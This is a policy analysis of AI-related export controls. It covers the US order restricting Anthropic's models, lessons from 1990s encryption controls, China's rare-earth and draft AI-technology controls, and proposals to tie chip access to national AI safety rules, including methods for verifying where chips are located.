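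Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticises the order for being too broad and for targeting a single company. Earlier letters had usually restricted sales to particular customers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were still in court, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company. The evidence is circumstantial. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order, but OpenAI's restricted release two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

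Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which another part of the Commerce Department carried out. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not formally approve the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

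Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, but wants Congress to write a licensing law with clear standards and a defined procedure. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a law. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure, which suggests that the procedure is not entirely voluntary.

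### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried before to restrict software that anyone could copy. Until the end of 1996 it treated most strong encryption programs as munitions, and a company generally needed a licence to send them anywhere except Canada. Firms could usually export programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys and offered everyone else a weaker version. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days, using otherwise idle computers.

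Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his strong encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet despite US export controls. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. In 1994, the State Department had allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook on cryptography, but not a disk containing the source code printed in it.

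The courts began to treat source code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and found the licensing system for source code unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could export most retail encryption after a technical review, and programmers could put source code online if they notified BIS.

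The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption, but mostly among people who used whatever came with their browser. Foreign governments and careful criminals could get PGP. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys made to comply with the controls, which let an attacker weaken and break connections that users believed were secure.

Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, just as nobody could recall copies of PGP, but the model is harder for a foreigner to replace. A good programmer with one computer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a leading AI model still takes thousands of chips and a skilled team. Refusing to export a model could therefore delay other countries longer than refusing to export encryption did. The government also has more power over a model that runs only on its developer's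 servers than it had over PGP, which prosecutors could never switch off. It made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours by sending one letter.

### Who has to wait

The value of delaying access to a model depends on who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how quickly sophisticated adversaries and defenders find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Sophisticated adversaries may steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a competing foreign model. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, often have fewer options.

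Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, λ. The chance that a member of the group still has no substitute after t years is:

e^(−λt)

In his main example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, about 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting. Publishing the model then would help the defenders more, if both groups found it equally useful.

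This does not show that developers should publish their weights. Petty criminals have almost no way to find a substitute, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. Commey's rates are illustrative, and each of the four policies he compared, from strict control to almost unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions. The model is useful mainly for showing what a government would have to estimate. The June order applied to foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, and officials published no estimate of how long either would take to find another model.

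Giving defenders first access to an AI model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, can avoid part of the problem. In Commey's model, defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Repairing a known weakness takes time, and defenders outside the chosen group still have to wait. The exemptions of 26 June went only to American organisations, although companies in many countries run the same software.

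Almost none of this applies to open-weight models. The government finished its voluntary review procedure in August 2026 but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the procedure excludes open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wants American developers to publish more of them. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, writes that officials told AI companies they were considering extending the procedure to these models. An extension could cover an American company that wanted to publish its weights, but it would give Washington no control over Kimi K3, because Moonshot trains and releases its models in China.

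## China as a controller: rare earths and AI technology

The Chinese government, unlike the American one, has control over Kimi K3. On 16 October 2026 it proposed to ban or require licenses for exports of 23 AI technologies. A year earlier, it had claimed authority over rare-earth magnets that foreign firms make in other countries. It took both steps unilaterally. China's export control law has come to resemble the American one, although China is the main target of American chip controls and three of the four multilateral export control regimes have never admitted it.

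### The 2020 Export Control Law

China's first export controls mainly served to meet its non-proliferation obligations, according to *China's New Export Control Regulations* (2024), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the MTCR. It had issued its own missile export rules in 2002, but the MTCR's members never agreed to admit it. China therefore has a vote on the common nuclear lists but not on those for missiles, chemicals or electronics.

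The Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020 and brought China's separate rules for nuclear, military and dual-use exports under one statute. Much of it resembles US export law. It provides for control lists, a catch-all for unlisted items, statements from end users, a list of restricted foreign buyers, and controls on releasing technology to foreigners. Officials weigh China's security and interests, its international commitments, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and the exporter's record.

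Article 48 of China's Export Control Law lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. The regimes' guidelines have no equivalent. The law thus authorises retaliation as well as non-proliferation controls.

### Rare earths in foreign-made goods

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

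On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. It also banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about 74% lower than a year earlier, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production. Exports recovered after the two governments reached a trade agreement in June.

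On 9 October 2025, China extended its export controls to five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with processing equipment and technology, some lithium batteries and graphite materials, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. It also applied its controls to certain foreign-made rare-earth goods for the first time, as the law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains.

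A foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese licence for either of two reasons. One was Chinese content. The rule covered listed goods, such as certain magnets, if controlled Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a Japanese firm might make a magnet worth $50 and want to sell it to a South Korean factory. The threshold would be:

0.1% × $50 = $0.05

If the magnet contained five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, the Japanese firm would need a licence from China's commerce ministry. Even a magnet with no Chinese material could need one if its maker used Chinese technology to mine, refine or recycle rare earths or to make magnets.

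Geopolitechs traces this system to Article 49 of the regulations that China issued under the Export Control Law in October 2024, and considers it inspired by the American foreign direct product rule. The technology test resembles that rule. The content test resembles a separate American rule on foreign goods with American parts, whose threshold is usually 25%, or $12.50 for the $50 magnet. The threshold is 10% for a few embargoed countries and zero for some items, including certain chipmaking machines.

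China's version covered only rare-earth goods, whereas BIS has applied its rule to many kinds of product. But China's version applied to sales to any country, and it offered no exemption to governments with similar controls of their own, though the United States had offered one in its controls on Russia.

A magnet maker would have had trouble complying, because refined dysprosium from different mines looks the same. To address this, China required each foreign exporter to pass a compliance notice to the next buyer. The ministry would have had few ways to check these notices abroad, but it could have stopped supplying a firm it distrusted. That threat is credible as long as the firm cannot buy enough refined rare earths elsewhere.

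### The truce with the United States

Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff the day after the October announcements. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to a truce. China suspended the six October announcements from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, according to Pillsbury. The United States suspended its "affiliates rule" for a year. The rule had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they held a stake of at least 50%.

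On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the Chinese suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

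In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China announced that it would in principle refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. China has separately suspended this policy until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on dual-use exports to American military users, announced at the same time as the policy, remains in force.

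China also continues to require licences for the first seven rare earths, according to Global Rift. The terms of the truce support this. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths to benefit American users and their suppliers, which would be unnecessary if China had stopped requiring licences. A general licence is valuable to a regular buyer because China normally issues a separate licence for each shipment. The ministry's draft rules of September 2025 would let an exporter use each licence for only one customs declaration, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom seeks feedback on draft regulations on dual-use export licenses* (2025).

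Manufacturers in other countries benefited from the suspension of the October rules, which applied worldwide, but their governments had no part in the talks that will decide whether the rules return in January.

### The AI draft of October 2026

China proposed its AI controls under a different law, the Foreign Trade Law, which lets the government keep a catalogue of technologies that firms may not export or may export only with a licence. Officials have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, they added technology for recommending content to users, which gave the Chinese government a say in any deal that included TikTok's algorithm.

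The new draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The AI bans would cover software that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure.

China's draft export controls could require a licence for AI models that have at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). A model's parameters are mostly its weights. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. The draft also covers the design of some AI and memory chips, as well as AI tools for finding weaknesses in software.

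A parameter count is even easier to calculate than the number of training operations, which BIS used in 4E091, but it is a worse guide to what a model can do. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it for longer. The test for world-leading abilities could cover such a model, but officials would have to measure those abilities.

The ministry says its controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes how this would work for AI models. The table applies that account to a foreign bank that wants to use a restricted Chinese model.

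| How the bank gets the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Uses it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence needed |
| Runs a small version on its own devices | No licence needed |
| Downloads weights that were already public | No licence needed |
| Downloads weights that the developer wants to publish after the rules take effect | The developer gets an automatic licence first |
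| Rents it from the developer's own cloud abroad | The developer may get an automatic licence |
| Has the developer install it on the bank's servers | The developer needs an ordinary licence |

The ministry says it would generally grant an automatic licence as soon as a developer applied. The same procedure would cover Chinese firms that build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips manufactured there or do joint research using foreign resources.

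The draft's treatment of open-weight models limits what it can achieve. If a developer can get an automatic licence to publish a model, a foreign army can download it the same day, so refusing to install it on that army's servers would make little difference. The ordinary licence therefore matters mainly for closed models. But developers would have to apply before publishing, so the government would learn of a release in advance and could later stop approving applications automatically. Under American controls, BIS never had this opportunity because 4E091 exempted open-weight models.

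The draft does not treat a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, so it also avoids the main legal difficulty of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. This suits Chinese developers, who can keep selling access abroad. The government may still change that approach. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

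### Registration before the rules are final

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, but one obligation took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, firms must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) names three kinds of transaction:

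- selling ownership of the technology to a foreign buyer, for example by transferring a patent
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- letting a foreign company or person take ownership or control of technology in China

The third would cover some foreign takeovers of Chinese AI start-ups, even if no file left the country. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Registration also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

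DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had registered within a week, according to a state-media commentary on the Upstream News website (上游新闻, 2026). Registration lets officials see, before they settle the final rules, which foreign buyers want Chinese AI technology. It does not in itself let the ministry refuse a sale, because it is not an application for permission.

### What a foreign buyer has to do

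Under China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, licensing decisions depended mostly on who the buyer was and what it made. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* reports a presumption of denial for military users. The rules also extended restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of, much as the American affiliates rule did. China would review applications case by case when the buyer wanted rare earths to make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or for AI research with potential military uses. Other civilian buyers could expect better treatment, but they still had to explain how they would use the goods, and the exporter had to apply in Chinese.

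No alliance or treaty made a buyer eligible under China's controls. China's Export Control Law lets officials rate countries by risk, but it contains no country table like the one BIS publishes, so a buyer cannot look up its country's rating.

The truce gave the 16 American entities banned in April 2025 a way to buy from Chinese firms again, without requiring them to change their conduct. While the ban is suspended, Chinese firms may apply to supply them, and the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its rules, according to a ministry statement published by Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026).

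The accounts of the AI draft explain which transactions would need a licence but give no criteria for judging a foreign buyer. The one advantage they mention that depends on a state's status is "more convenience and support" for technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A developing country could therefore improve its access to Chinese AI by joining this China-led organisation, though the ministry has not explained what the extra support would include. Even under a ban, a foreign drug company could still license a Chinese platform for cell and gene therapy, or pay a Chinese firm to do research or manufacturing with it, because the draft does not control those arrangements.

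### Retaliation or non-proliferation

China's government presents its controls as ordinary security policy. It says the draft AI controls are routine and aimed at no particular country, and that other major economies also control such exports. It mainly argues that criminals or terrorists could use AI-written malicious code against power grids or government systems. The United States gave a similar reason for restricting Anthropic's models. In September 2026, the two governments set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents.

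Some of the rare-earth policy fits this account too. Missiles need heat-resistant magnets. China wrote the power to control foreign-made goods into its regulations a year before using it, so the October 2025 rules were not simply an improvised response. It has also kept its ban on exports to American military users while easing restrictions on civilian ones, as a government worried about weapons would.

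The timing of China's controls suggests retaliation. China announced its metals ban a day after new American chip controls, its first rare-earth licences two days after new tariffs, and its October 2025 rules ten days after the affiliates rule. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that the ministry's spokesman presented the October rules as a response to both diversion and the affiliates rule. China then suspended the October rules in return for American concessions. This suggests that foreign-made magnets posed no urgent military danger, since a truce over tariffs would not have removed one.

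The October 2025 rules therefore look more like a bargaining tool than a non-proliferation measure, although China could have had both aims. The April 2025 licences are harder to classify. China introduced them in response to tariffs but has kept them through the truce, and they give officials a lasting record of who buys its rare earths and for what.

Retaliation explains less of the AI draft. China published it three weeks after agreeing with the United States to reduce some tariffs, and the United States had taken no comparable measure that month. Wendy Cutler, an American trade expert, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that the United States might respond with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

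A commercial motive explains much of the draft. The ban on malicious code is easy to defend on security grounds, but the draft would also require licences for the engineering of large polysilicon plants, which make the raw material for solar panels, and ban exports of the technology for making a new type of solar cell. The ministry cites military and space uses of solar power. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave the broader reason that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to stop its core technologies from leaking abroad.

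That reason is hard to reconcile with China's complaint at the United Nations that export controls unduly restrict developing states. A country that wants to build its own solar industry could now need China's permission to buy the most advanced production technology, but could still buy finished panels freely.

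## Proposals to refuse technology to states without AI safety rules

Several researchers have proposed that suppliers of AI technology refuse it to states without AI safety rules. Neither the United States nor China makes such rules a condition of access to American chips or Chinese AI technology, so a foreign government cannot currently gain access by regulating AI well. Under the proposals, a state could qualify by controlling its own AI companies, much as a state could once buy reactors by accepting full-scope nuclear safeguards. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

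### Certifying a state's rules

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. One of their models is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The AI version would work as follows:

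1. States agree on minimum rules for AI companies and data centres, write them into national law and set up regulators.
2. The organisation checks that each state has adopted the rules and can enforce them, and certifies the states that pass.
3. Members refuse to export AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified states.
4. Members also ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
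5. In a stricter version, a state must impose both bans to keep its own certificate.

One possible standard would require national licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have needed a licence. National regulators would inspect the firms, so the organisation's staff would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A small state without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

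Under the import ban, a Canadian bank, for example, could not buy a fraud-detection service built on a model trained in an uncertified state. The ban would put pressure even on states that do not need foreign chips, but it would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot tell from software where the underlying model was trained.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, that each government would rather let the others punish a violator. Under the stricter version, a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified state would lose its own certificate and therefore its access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues concede that if one important market left, it could set off a chain of exits.

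Proponents point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists states with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The increase suggests that governments will change their laws when their standing in foreign markets is at stake. It is weaker evidence that the new laws reduce money laundering, which is hard to measure.

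### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set standards for the largest training runs and monitor companies and data centres directly, at first remotely and later perhaps through inspections. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would let a country import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if the agency gave assurances that the country was complying. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again, which current American rules do not allow China to do.

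Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, whereas many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. The agreement would also not affect most trade, because fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter.

He suggests building the system in stages. Suppliers would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, then audit samples of chips, then add security features to the hardware. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage. The plan is easier to start this way because the early stages would also help the United States enforce its existing controls, but Washington could stop there and never change the requirement for obtaining chips.

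In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a different situation, in which the United States and China have already agreed to limit dangerous AI development and need to check on each other. One measure they consider is shared export controls. The parties would keep a common list of controlled countries, and exporters would need a licence from an international authority. China, now the main target, would then help decide which countries to refuse. An international licensing authority would go further than any of the four export control regimes, which leave each decision to the exporting state.

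*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI treaties and found export controls on AI chips in three of them. One of the three, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes using the controls to help enforce a worldwide limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. The same limit would apply to all states, including those with good national rules.

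### A neutral state under each system

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance. Even if it had licensed AI developers and data centres exactly as Trager and colleagues suggest, the United States would still have placed it in the middle of its January 2025 country groups and capped its chip imports. The table compares Switzerland with two other kinds of state.

| State | US country groups of 2025 | Trager and colleagues' certificate | Belfield's agreement |
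|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, with sound AI rules | Capped | Meets the safety condition, but a supplier may still refuse | May import while it complies |
| A top-group US ally with no AI rules | No cap for its own companies | Refused | Refused large quantities |
| A state under a US arms embargo, with sound AI rules | Presumption of denial | Meets the safety condition, but a supplier may still refuse | May import while it complies, if the agency will assess it |

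The proposals would therefore change most for American allies, which could lose access they now have, and might change little for a rival. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for buying chips, because suppliers already take other factors into account. In that version, a state would have to meet the safety requirement in addition to the political one.

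Suppliers have a reason to keep geopolitical controls alongside a safety certificate, because the certificate would cover only civilian AI and an army can use the same chips. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the EU's AI Act excludes systems made solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and similar exclusions recur in the other jurisdictions surveyed. A state could therefore import chips, regulate civilian AI well and still train targeting software with them. Trager and colleagues reply that civilian rules are urgent in their own right, since private companies build most frontier AI, and that governments can test methods on civilian AI before applying them to armed forces.

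### Who would certify the United States and China?

A body that can cut states off from the chip trade needs judges whom both rich and poor states trust. Trager and colleagues consider making it a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while giving other states a voice. States with frontier companies would then help judge their own compliance, but they might not join without that influence.

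Governments can set aside even a clear standard for political reasons, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it exempted India in 2008. Published audits would make such an exemption obvious, though they would not prevent it, and a refused state could use them to see what to fix. A standard open to every country should also be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a list of favoured allies. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect safety if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily, with a separate exception for essential security interests.

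The United States might fail the test itself. PBS reported in March 2026 that the White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, a policy very different from national licences for models, firms and data centres. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, Taiwan would have to stop supplying chips to Nvidia's American customers, and the Netherlands would have to stop selling lithography machines to American factories. Neither is likely to do that, because both rely on the United States for their defence. The United States would probably join only if it was sure of passing or could write the standard.

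Belfield expects China to be left out of the agency at first because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. An agency made up of American allies would reintroduce the political requirement through its membership. Belfield answers the charge that the proposal is antagonistic by saying that China is already cut off, so an agreement that could relax the controls in return for proof of safe conduct would be an improvement. This argument is persuasive only if China can request an assessment and expect a fair one. China could also respond to a refusal by restricting rare earths.

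In March 2026 the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until the country has strong safeguards. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries that lack safeguards for AI safety, workers and the environment, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The United States would impose the ban unilaterally rather than through an international body. Because the requirement covers more than safety, a country with excellent model testing but weak labour law could fail it.

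The bill would at least hold foreigners to the same requirements as Americans, but it is unlikely to pass. PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium, and that opponents said it would give China the lead in AI. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records that the House version went to two committees in June. A rival bill would still select countries on political grounds. BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips going to named "countries of concern", including China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, regardless of their AI rules.

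### Checking the location and use of chips

A supplier that sells chips on condition of safe conduct has to find out whether the buyer keeps its promise. The easier part is checking that the chips are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how the timing check that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule could work. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

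200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000

Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the chips' value.

An owner can evade the method by adding delay to hide where a chip is, or by using an unusually fast private line to make it seem closer than it is. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key can answer from another machine. The method also cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest combining it with inspections and random recalls, in which an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to an American embassy or another approved office. Recalls need not disrupt a data centre much, since one study found that operators already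 replaced about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year.

Knowing where chips are is enough to enforce a ban on sales to China, but enforcing a safety agreement also requires knowing how they are used. A chip in Zurich could be running a hospital's software or training a model that Swiss law forbids. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, were the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but the company designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. Software that looks for patterns in power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it.

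Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the meters would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the work of technology that does not yet exist, if governments are willing to let them in. They also favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside could run a model that answers users' questions, but would be of little use in a large training run. A supplier could sell such groups to a state it only partly trusted, instead of refusing to sell it anything.

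Finding undeclared chips is harder than monitoring declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to particular sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Trager and colleagues suggest a licensing threshold of 1,000 chips, so a data centre about ten times that size might escape satellite detection. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, smaller hidden sites will matter more.

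### When a refused state makes its own chips

Belfield acknowledges that a new agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, but argues that existing controls already do this, that smuggling was relatively small, and that an independent supply chain was years or even decades away. Huawei's growing output and later estimates of smuggling into China have weakened this argument.

A state could also comply until it had filled its data centres and then break the agreement, a weakness of the shared controls that Scher and Thiergart discuss. Suppliers could not take the chips back. Belfield replies that chips go out of date quickly, so the state would soon need new ones. He also mentions chips that stop working unless a foreign authority keeps renewing their permission to run. These would solve the suppliers' problem, but few governments would want another country to be able to shut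 down computers used in places such as hospitals.

The case for acting soon is that few companies can make advanced chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few years, and they propose controlling the manufacturing equipment as well as the chips. Ansari warns that this concentration of chipmaking may fade at about the time the hardware for verifying a treaty is ready.

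China's participation matters most. If China stayed outside an agreement and had chips to spare, a state that the members refused could buy from Huawei instead of changing its laws to meet the safety rules. If China joined, a refused state would have almost nowhere else to buy chips, but Chinese and American officials would first have to accept each other's inspections.
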